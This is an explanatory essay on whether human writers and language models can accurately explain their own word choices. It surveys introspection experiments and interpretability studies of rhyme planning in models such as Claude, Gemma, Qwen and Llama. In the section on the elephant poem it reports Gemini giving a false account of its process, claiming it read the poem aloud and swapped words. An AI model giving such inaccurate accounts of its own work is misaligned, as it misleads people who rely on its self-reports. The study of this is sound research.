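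In the recordings, writers moved constantly between planning, writing and revising, instead of doing them in sequence as textbooks describe. They might interrupt a half-finished sentence to change the plan. Flower and Hayes found that writers work towards goals, many of which they create along the way, and that they sometimes replace a major goal because of what they have learned by writing.

A writer can have a real purpose and be wrong about when it arose. Suppose a poet starts with a woman at a window, writes "a single light" because it rhymes, sees that the image is hopeful, and builds the rest of the poem around hope. A month later she says that she chose "light" to express hope. Hope did guide the poem, and it may be why she kept the word, but it played no part in her thinking of the word. If she had spoken her thoughts aloud as she wrote, a recording could reveal the order of events,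 but not why "light" occurred to her in the first place.

Nisbett and Wilson illustrate this blind spot with an everyday example from the psychologist George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name produce it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. Well-known writers have described their work similarly. Stephen Spender wrote of "a dim cloud of an idea" that had to be condensed into words, and Henry James of dropping an idea into "the deep well of unconscious cerebration" in the hope that it would come back improved. Nisbett and Wilson took these accounts from a collection edited by Brewster Ghiselin, whose contributors almost all describe themselves as bystanders to their own creative work. These accounts are also self-reports, and a writer might repeat the shared theory of the inspired artist without checking it,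 though one who says "I don't know where it came from" is at least not inventing a cause.

In "The Philosophy of Composition" (1846), published the year after "The Raven", Edgar Allan Poe insisted that no part of the poem was due to accident or intuition and that he had worked it out step by step like a mathematical problem. He said that he first settled on a length of about a hundred lines, then on beauty as the effect and sadness as the tone. He wanted a one-word refrain with a long "o" and an "r" because of how they sound, which led him to "Nevermore". He then needed a creature that could repeat the word without understanding it, thought of a parrot, and replaced it with a raven to suit the tone.

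Readers have doubted this story ever since. T. S. Eliot wondered in 1948 whether Poe was playing a hoax or had deceived himself. Poe had reviewed Charles Dickens's *Barnaby Rudge*, a novel with a talking raven. He mentions the book at the start of his essay, yet he presents his own raven as the result of reasoning about which birds can speak. "The Raven" also has a "silken, sad, uncertain rustling of each purple curtain". In Elizabeth Barrett's "Lady Geraldine's Courtship", published a few months earlier in a volume that Poe reviewed, a purple curtain stirs in the air, and "curtain" rhymes with "uncertain". Poe's essay does not mention her. Like the students who named Tide, he gave reasons that fit the words and left out a likely source of them, though he may have done so deliberately.

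Even so, some of what Poe says could be true. He reports that "Nevermore" was the first word that came to him once he knew the sound he wanted. If so, his requirements could explain why he accepted the word, and perhaps helped bring it to mind, but it still came to him without any calculation he could describe.

### What the crossings-out can show

No early working draft of "The Raven" is known that could settle the matter. Where drafts do survive, they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the writer's memory or honesty. Wilfred Owen's 1917 poem "Anthem for Doomed Youth" was called "Anthem for Dead Youth" in an earlier draft, and the manuscripts include suggestions in the handwriting of his friend Siegfried Sassoon. We therefore know that "dead" was a real alternative to "doomed" and that another person influenced the poem. A draft like this would disprove a poet's claim that the title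 had come to him complete.

A draft is an incomplete record, however. Owen may have considered and dismissed a dozen other adjectives without writing them down. Changing "dead" to "doomed" brings in young men who are still alive and waiting to die, and it also avoids a rather flat word, but the crossing-out doesn't show which of these mattered to him. We need either the writer's testimony or a pattern across many changes to learn the reason.

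A writer's testimony is most useful when it concerns things the writer attended to at the time. Nisbett and Wilson, though sceptical, accept that people know a good deal about their own plans, intentions and focus of attention, and can sometimes use this knowledge to explain their behaviour better than an observer could. They add that this knowledge can also mislead, because what was most vivid to the person may have had no effect. A poet may remember that she tried "lamp" and rejected it, which no reader could know from the finished poem. She may also remember deciding, before she wrote the second line, that it should end on something small and bright. The Lund experiments show that memory for a rejected option can be poor, but she can check hers against the notebook.

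Revision can then show whether the intention had any effect. Suppose the notebook has "end on something small and bright" written above several attempts at the line. She crossed out "sail", which rhymes with nothing nearby, then "kite", which rhymes but is neither small nor bright enough in a dark harbour, and kept "light", which meets both requirements. These drafts are far better evidence than a reason given afterwards, because they show her rejecting words that didn't fit the rhyme or the intention. They explain why she kept "light" once she had thought of it, but if she thought of it because of the lighthouse at breakfast, she may never find out.

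## Is a model introspecting when it explains its own poem?

Language models describe drafting and revising their poems, but there may be no drafts to check, as there can be in a poet's notebook. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The poem has three rhyming couplets and begins "Gentle giants, grey and grand, / Across the savanna, slow they stand."

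Gemini then listed six steps that a human poet might well follow. According to the list, it had brainstormed about elephants and jotted down phrases, pictured an elephant family on the savanna, included the trumpeting for its sound, taken wisdom and strength as its theme, and chosen a simple rhyme scheme. The last step on the list was reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the wording until it felt right.

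### What could be true in the elephant account

The last step is false. Gemini can't read a poem aloud before sending it, and this version didn't revise either. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a claim to have adjusted the wording might make sense for a model that reasons before it replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not, so it wrote each word once and had nowhere to make notes.

Other steps correspond to something in the computation if we read them generously. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that thinking about the characteristics of elephants could mean having activations that represent those characteristics. Once the first two lines rhymed, the model was continuing text that contained a couplet, which made further couplets more likely. That is a real cause of the rhyme scheme, but it is different from picking a scheme in advance. Gemini also called the scheme AABB, which leaves out the third couplet.

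Gemini's explanations of individual lines are harder to judge. One was that it had included the trumpeting because the sound is distinctive. But the association between elephants and trumpeting would very probably have made "trumpet" likely anyway, so that reason may have played no part in the choice.

Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account is most likely an imitation of human reports. The training texts include many people's descriptions of how they work, and a model can produce a convincing one without drawing on anything about how it wrote this poem. Reading aloud is the kind of detail we would expect it to copy. They judged which explanation was most plausible without examining Gemini's activations, so parts of the account could still have drawn on how Gemini wrote the poem.

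Two more samples in their appendix, from the older Gemini 1.0, make imitation look even more likely. Both poems open with the same couplet as the first, apart from the spelling "gray". Yet Gemini wrote in one explanation that it had considered alternatives to "gentle giants", and in the other that it had revised the poem by "substituting words like 'massive' for 'grand'". Taken literally, that would have put "massive" into the poem, which still has "grand". Perhaps "grand" replaced "massive" instead, but "massive" wouldn't have rhymed with "stand". Three poems are a small sample, but because they all share an opening, the models seem to have been very likely to produce it from the start, without trying out alternatives.

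### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan think that models can introspect in a limited sense. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their definition doesn't require the knowledge to be direct, or unavailable to anyone else. The model's account of its elephant poem still doesn't meet this definition, because nothing suggests that how it actually wrote the poem led it to describe these steps.

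Their example of success is a model estimating its own temperature. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for its temperature directly, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". It made mistakes, such as answering "low" after a dull sentence written at the high setting. But when it was right, the temperature had shaped the sentence and the sentence had led to the answer, so the report met their definition.

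Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too generous. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can correctly report that you have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have found out the same way.

They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than any third party could with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider might still learn the same thing with more computation. In the invented test of "light", for example, the tester needed 60 samples to find out whether the rhyme and the theme mattered. It would count as introspection if a model could reliably give the right answer in one sentence and another model reading the couplet could not.

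Song and colleagues also tested how well newer models estimate their temperature. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Across temperatures from 0 to 2, the models nearly always said their temperature was high when asked for a crazy sentence and low when asked for a factual one. In a second experiment, they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and they did no better than chance at either.

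This doesn't rule out introspection about words. The sampling software applies the temperature outside the model's layers, whereas a rhyme that made "light" more likely would have done so in the activations, which the model might be able to access. But the experiment shows that a model can give a sensible-looking assessment of itself that depends on how the user worded the request.

### Four conditions for introspection

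Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for a self-report to demonstrate introspective awareness, and the elephant account does badly on all of them.

| Condition | What it requires | The elephant account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Mixed: the poem is in couplets, but Gemini didn't read it aloud |
| Grounding | If the internal state had been different, the description would have been different too | No evidence |
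| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, not through the text it has written | No evidence: anyone could find the true parts by reading the poem |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own before or while describing it | No evidence |

Models' statements about themselves are often accurate without being grounded. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without examining its own structure. To test whether the elephant account is grounded, someone could give Gemini a poem by another writer and present it as Gemini's own. If Gemini still described brainstorming, picturing the savanna and revising, the description would not depend on how the poem was written. Comșa and Shanahan say that a model could take over another model's conversation and act as if it had been the speaker all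 along, which is partly why they asked for the poem and the account in a single reply.

Internality rules out the temperature example as well, since Gemini worked out the setting from its own sentence. It would also rule out a model that wrote "light", noticed that it rhymes with "night" and correctly gave the rhyme as its reason.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model to make it likely to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The answer would be true and its cause would be internal, but the model would not have recognised its own state before naming it. Similarly, if "wisdom" was active while Gemini wrote about elephants, Gemini could name wisdom as the theme without having registered that the idea had guided the poem. Lindsey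 says his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accurate reports could never settle whether a model is introspecting. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measurement passes a threshold might be right every time without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. They also point out that a model relies on its internal states when it judges whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence from inside the model that it represents its own representations.

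That matters if we want to know whether a model has something like human self-awareness. Someone who only wants to know why "light" is in the poem doesn't need it. They would learn more from an accurate, grounded and internal report than from the couplet alone, even if the mechanism behind the report were very simple.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your expression or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access. To test for it in a model, researchers compare the model with an outsider, usually another language model, that has the same evidence. Nisbett and Wilson similarly compared people's explanations with strangers' guesses.

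Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own answers. For example, they might ask a model for the second letter of the response it would give if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would say "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on kinds of question that neither had seen in training.

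| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers by Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Short answers by GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether a hint or a challenge would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own short answers better than the other did, so the difference can't just be that one was more capable. Giving the outsider more examples didn't close the gap. The training examples included only the model's most likely answer, but afterwards Llama's predictions also tracked how often it gave each possible answer. On one task, the average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for an outsider. A model with this kind of access might be able to report that "velvet" had only a small chance of appearing, even though nothing in the poem shows this.

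The ability was narrow. When GPT-4o had to predict the third word of its own response, it did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Models also failed to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts the second letter of its answer by silently working out the answer first. That could work for a short answer like "Togo", but a whole story would be too long to work out before the first word of the reply.

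Even if a model could predict every word of its poem, it might not know why it would write those words. The last row of the table is closer to a question about reasons because it concerns what would influence the answer, and Llama had no advantage there.

### Which of two words comes next?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suspected that a model might predict its own answers better than an outsider could, even without introspecting. Similar models tend to give similar answers, so each can predict the other fairly well by considering what it would say itself. Since every model is most similar to itself, a fair test needs an outsider that is almost the same model.

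They tested 21 openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Some differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. In one experiment, the models chose between two possible next words. The researchers could read off the true preference from the probabilities. With the invented figures for "The night was", the preference for "still" over "velvet" would be

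$$\Delta = \log P(\text{still}) - \log P(\text{velvet}) = \log \frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx 1.39$$

A score of zero would mean that the words were equally likely, and a negative score would mean that "velvet" was more likely. The researchers also asked the model questions about the choice, such as which word was a better continuation, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. They asked each question with the words in both orders, in case the model tended to pick whichever came first.

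If models had privileged access, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than a near-identical model's, but they did not. Similar models did predict each other better than dissimilar ones. An experiment on grammar, in which models judged pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, also found no advantage for a model predicting itself. The correlation between models' answers and probabilities in that experiment never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models usually identified the correct sentence, so they must have understood the questions.

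The word experiment comes closest to the question about "velvet", but it has two important limits. First, which word is better is a different question from which word the model is more likely to write. A model could give "still" a higher probability and sincerely call "velvet" the better word, just as a poet can admire a word she rarely uses, and the experiment would count this as a mismatch. Second, the researchers asked about preferences, not reasons. They accept that larger, closed models might do better, and unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models they tested to predict themselves.

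*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. Lindsey thinks models really are better at predicting themselves, because they can use the same learned concepts that produce their behaviour. He calls this self-modelling and says it doesn't show that a model is aware of what it is doing. If he is right, a model could correctly say that it would probably rhyme "night" with "light", because it would do the same again if asked, without any access to what happened the first time.

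### Giving a model reasons that we already know

When a model chooses "light" in a poem, nobody knows how much the rhyme counted compared with the image. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and then asking the models about them. The choices were between products and services, such as flats and refrigerators.

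They invented 100 shoppers, mostly with familiar names, and gave each one something to choose. Macbeth, for example, was looking for a flat. The options varied in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height, and each of these had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. For an option whose features had the values $x_1$ to $x_5$, the score was

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

The shopper always took the option with the higher score. If Macbeth's weights were −80 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, he would give up a lot of natural light to avoid a high ceiling. No model could infer this from what people usually want. The models received 50 choices by each shopper but never the weights.

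After training, the researchers had the models make new choices to work out how heavily they actually weighed each feature. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models what those weights were. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

The stated weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the same models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge could explain very little of the accuracy. But the reports were far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the real weights.

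The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best known result for people, about 0.80. Training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. When the models chose for new shoppers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But those preferences were not random, so an outsider might have guessed some of them from common sense.

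Plunkett and colleagues don't know how the models did it. A model might consult the weights it uses when it chooses. Or the training that gave it a preference for low ceilings might also have taught it to say that it prefers them. The preference and the report would then agree because they came from the same training, and if only the preference later changed, the model would still report the old one.

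A model might have learned that it generally favours plain words, and say so whenever someone asks about its style. That could be true of most of its poems and still be the wrong explanation for "light", if the model chose that word for the rhyme. Plunkett and colleagues tested reports about how a model weighs factors across many choices, which is different from knowing what decided a particular one.

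### The evidence from 2026

More recent tests have not settled whether models have privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results mixed.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the most relevant negative result. Researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes would affect their own behaviour. This resembles asking whether a model would still have written "light" if the first line had ended in "day". Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well when trained on the same information about it. As Adair and Spinner argued about people, such a result doesn't prove a lack of introspective access, but the models' predictions gave no sign of that access.

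*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. A model answered a question and explained its answer, and other models used the explanation to predict what it would do next. They predicted better with the model's own explanation than with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Some models might have benefited from access to their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce any. However, the replacement explanations always came from a different model family. Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection therefore still applies, because a near-identical model might have explained the behaviour just as well.

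Singh and colleagues found a different weakness in an earlier test. In that test, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label based on the model's own activations, and had to predict the labels for new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could detect its own internal states. But for one version of the labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well. When the researchers changed another version so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label. A model can therefore make a correct statement about its activations by reading the text, and it could easily be doing so when it says "I was working towards a rhyme".

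An outsider might have less evidence to work from when a model chooses between two almost equally good words. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) builds its tests around a model's arbitrary preferences for a similar reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report their own low-level internal signals, but it leaves open whether an outsider could learn to report those signals too.

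Of these studies, Song, Mahowald and Hu's comparison of two possible next words still comes closest to testing word choice. A more direct test could adapt the method of Plunkett and colleagues to verse. Researchers would train a model to give random weights to rhyme, rarity and length when it picks a word, then ask why it ended a line with "light". A near-identical model would be given the same training examples and poem and try to explain the first model's choice. The researchers could then alter the first model's preference for rhyme directly in its activations. If its explanation changed to match while the other model still cited the rhyme, that would be good evidence that the first model's explanation came from whatever produced the word.

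## Does a model have a word in mind before writing it?

A model asked about the last word of a couplet might say "I chose it for the rhyme" or "I built the line towards it". The first answer is true if the rhyme helped to produce the word, even if only at the last moment. The second is true only if the word was also influencing the model's choices earlier, while it wrote the rest of the line. Readers can't tell from the poem which answer is true, because a line written to end in "rabbit" may be identical to one where "rabbit" happened to fit.

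Researchers have studied the causes of rhyme more closely than those of any other stylistic choice, largely because rhyme is easier to study. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that general principles predict where a rhyme word will come and what kind of word it will be, but the words just before it don't determine it. Researchers therefore know what to look for, and where, several words in advance. They can change the rhyme by altering one word in the line above, and they can check thousands of results automatically with a pronouncing dictionary. A choice such as "velvet" over "still" has none of these advantages, since it can come anywhere in a line and no dictionary lists the words that would have had the same effect.

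### The rabbit couplet

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from October 2024, was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the most likely token at every step, so random sampling didn't affect the result. According to Anthropic, the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan, and expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

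Activations are hard to read directly because each number takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features. A feature is a component that tends to become active for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The researchers traced backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that contributed to it. The substitute copies the model imperfectly, so they then altered the same features in Claude itself to see whether the poem changed.

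The trace led back to the line break, before the first word of the second line. Information from "it", at the end of the first line, had activated features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" six words later.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and the model could still have used attention to find the rhyme in the first line. The change had an effect only when made at the line break.

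The planned word also influenced the words before it. The researchers traced the causes of "like", in the middle of the line, and found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared and the line took a form that suited "habit". So part of the true reason Claude wrote "like" was that it planned to write "rabbit" later in the line.

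Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", so the rhyme doesn't explain why Claude chose "rabbit". The obvious explanation is the carrot, but the researchers suppressed only the planned words, not the carrot, so this part remains a guess.

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, Claude had originally written "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where "hop and bounce" leads up to the rabbit. One of their listed successes ends in "hare", so the features may represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

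That 70% measures how often Claude follows a plan the researchers inserted, not how often it makes its own. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned or their features didn't capture the plan. They also call their cases a biased sample and say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The couplet shows that a model can write towards a rhyme, but readers can't assume it produced any particular rhyme this way.

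### Choosing an ending and writing towards it

The experiment involves two kinds of planning, and the first can happen without the second. Maar and colleagues call them forward planning, which creates an early representation of the word or sound to come, and backward planning, which uses that representation to produce the words in between. A poet could settle on "light" before starting a line and then write exactly the line she would have written anyway. She would have planned forward but not backward, so she would be wrong to say "I built the line towards it."

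*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the word "planning" only when there is causal evidence that a model's representation of a later word both leads it to write that word and shapes the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the example doesn't meet the second condition.

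An earlier definition sets out what a tester has to do. For Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, a feature is part of a plan for a later word if it passes two tests:

1. **Future-token encoding.** The researchers translate what the feature contributes into scores for the whole vocabulary. The later word has to come near the top.
2. **Precursor influence.** They subtract the feature from the activations at an early position and let the model write on from there. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and the planned word has to change, and the planned word has to disappear.

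If a feature encodes the word but affects the output only immediately before the word appears, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided when the word is already in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there. They also leave it undecided when subtracting the feature produces nonsense.

They gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B Instruct, a small open model from Google, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nothing in the model passed both tests. When they examined what had produced "habit", they found one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, which responded to wording like "had to grab" and "must". The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the final word.

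Gemma could therefore truthfully say that it chose "habit" because it rhymes with "grab it" and suits someone who can't help himself but, on this evidence, not that it had been working towards the word. The method can detect planning in this model, because it did so when Gemma wrote code. In one program, Gemma wrote a comma partly because a "1" was coming later in the same command. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

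### The rhyme's sound in 23 open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the original experiment, because they have no access to Claude's activations. Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method and used it on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten families of rhymes and averaged the activations at the end of the lines in each family. To move a model from rhyme A to rhyme B, they added the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

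$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

They added this vector, $s$, at a single token and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words that led up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

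Adding the vector at the last word of the first line steered all the models toward the new rhyme, though two of the weakest at rhyming produced it much less often than they had produced the old one. Adding the vector at the line break, where the plan for "rabbit" had been, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Changing the activations at "wing" is close to changing the word itself. It shows that the sound of the first line causes the rhyme in the second, but the result would be the same if the model retrieved that sound only when it reached the last word. To test whether the model had prepared for the rhyme earlier, the researchers took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, hid the first line and measured how often the model still finished with the same rhyme.

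All 23 models did so more often than chance. Topic could explain part of this, since a first line about the moon encourages a second line that leads to "night" even if nothing has to rhyme. But when the researchers steered a model towards a different rhyme after the same first line, its new words led to the new rhyme about as reliably, so something about the target sound had affected the earlier words. This is evidence that the models write towards a rhyme, though not necessarily towards a particular word.

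### Qwen models look back late

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They had the models write a second line for each of 985 first lines on 43 topics, then used features to trace what had produced the rhyme in up to 100 successful couplets per model. For example, given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These caused attention to copy the sound of "stayed" from the end of the first line, which eventually led to "laid".

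Replacing the sound features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, so the models planned forward in this limited sense. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. The words in the middle of the second line changed as well. To see whether these changes helped, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the new wording didn't prepare for it any better than the old wording had.

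They did find a few shorter plans. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the phrase "in the night". In those cases, the model may have written "in the" because "night" was coming, even if "night" did not affect how the line began.

Both studies tested Qwen models, but in different ways. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and pushed the model towards the rhyme they wanted, which may have hidden a small effect from the words in between. The results would be consistent if the rhyme makes certain wordings slightly more likely while the model still makes most of its choice at the end.

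### Present in the activations but not used

A model can also encode the coming rhyme at the line break without that information affecting the word it writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the rhyme word from the activations at one position. In the largest model of each family, the probe's predictions were clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the next line.

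They then tested whether the models used this information. In one example, a model processed two lines that were identical except that one ended in "fright" and the other in "fear". The researchers copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model continue. If the continuation now rhymed with "fear", the activations at that position had influenced the rhyme. Copying them at the last word produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the activations from every layer at one position, with 100 continuations per model.

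| Model | Activations copied at the last word | Activations copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the copy at the line break. In that model, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break takes over around layer 30. Copying the single most effective layer at the line break changed the rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, accounted for most of the transfer. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large to be sampling error.

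In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break with some success, but the model took the rhyme from the word at the end of the previous line. Finding "night" in the activations before a line begins doesn't make "I had 'night' in mind" a true explanation unless the model also uses that information when it writes the line.

The same caution applies to a tool that turns activations into sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the tool describes Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, as planning to end a couplet on "rabbit". This suggests that the newer model also plans ahead, but a description doesn't test whether the plan affects the line. The description may also be unreliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that versions of the tool for Qwen2.5-7B could reconstruct the model's activations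 nearly as well when 99.3% of their statements were implausible. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" is stronger because suppressing the plan changed the line.

### A word that arrives too soon

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin claimed to have reproduced the rabbit result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing features at one position, but at no other, made the model write a different rhyme word. By September he had qualified the claim, explaining in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that the effective position was the last token before the rhyme word, not the line break. A change there can directly cause the model to output a word, whether or not it had a plan.

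The new study covered four open models with between 0.6 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. In the test closest to the original, three of them wrote a whole line while Jacopin altered features at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, he injected "around", hoping to change the rhyme from words like "about" to words like "found". Instead, the model began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples and then kept the original rhyme, as in "Around the town, she went about."

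Jacopin found no evidence of a plan at the line break across 8,640 lines, including unaltered ones for comparison. The intervention raised the number of lines ending in the new rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720, but "around" belongs to that rhyme, so a line that merely repeated it counted as a success. When he excluded lines in which "around" had already appeared before the end, 20 lines ended in the new rhyme without the intervention and only 4 with it.

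In case he had altered the wrong features, he also replaced all the activations at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem that differed only in the word before the break. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test was large enough to detect a plan that worked as little as 1.4% of the time.

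Jacopin's result is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep its rhyme at the line break, but much weaker evidence about when it chooses a word. His replacement left the original rhyme word in place just before the line break, where the model could still use it, and most of Ma and Rui's models took the rhyme from there. Jacopin thinks the simplest account is that these models choose the rhyme at the moment of writing, but he calls this "an inference from absence" and no longer presents it as a finding.

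### Why do the results differ?

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than his models, and Hanna and Ameisen found planning more often in larger Qwen models. In a simpler task, models completed "Someone who handles financial records is" and had to choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an", and removing its features for "accountant" made it do so less often.

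But a larger model doesn't necessarily plan in the same place as a smaller one. Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the rhyme at the line break, while Gemma2 9B did. Training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text always supplies the correct next word. A model that wrongly favours "a" never has to finish the sentence after its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, so it could encourage planning. None of these studies tests that idea on rhyme, although Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in post-trained models.

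The researchers also looked for different things. Lindsey and colleagues started from "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards, so they could find whatever had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with his models and searched instead for features that push a rhyming word into the output. Such features are likely to act just before the word appears, so his search could have missed a plan stored in another form. A test at the line break will also miss a rhyme stored at the last word of the first line, where Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested.

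Models may still form plans that no current tool detects, which could explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in some poems. This explanation is less convincing for Gemma 2 2B, because replacing all the activations at the line break would have moved any plan stored there. But a plan spread over several positions could have survived the replacement.

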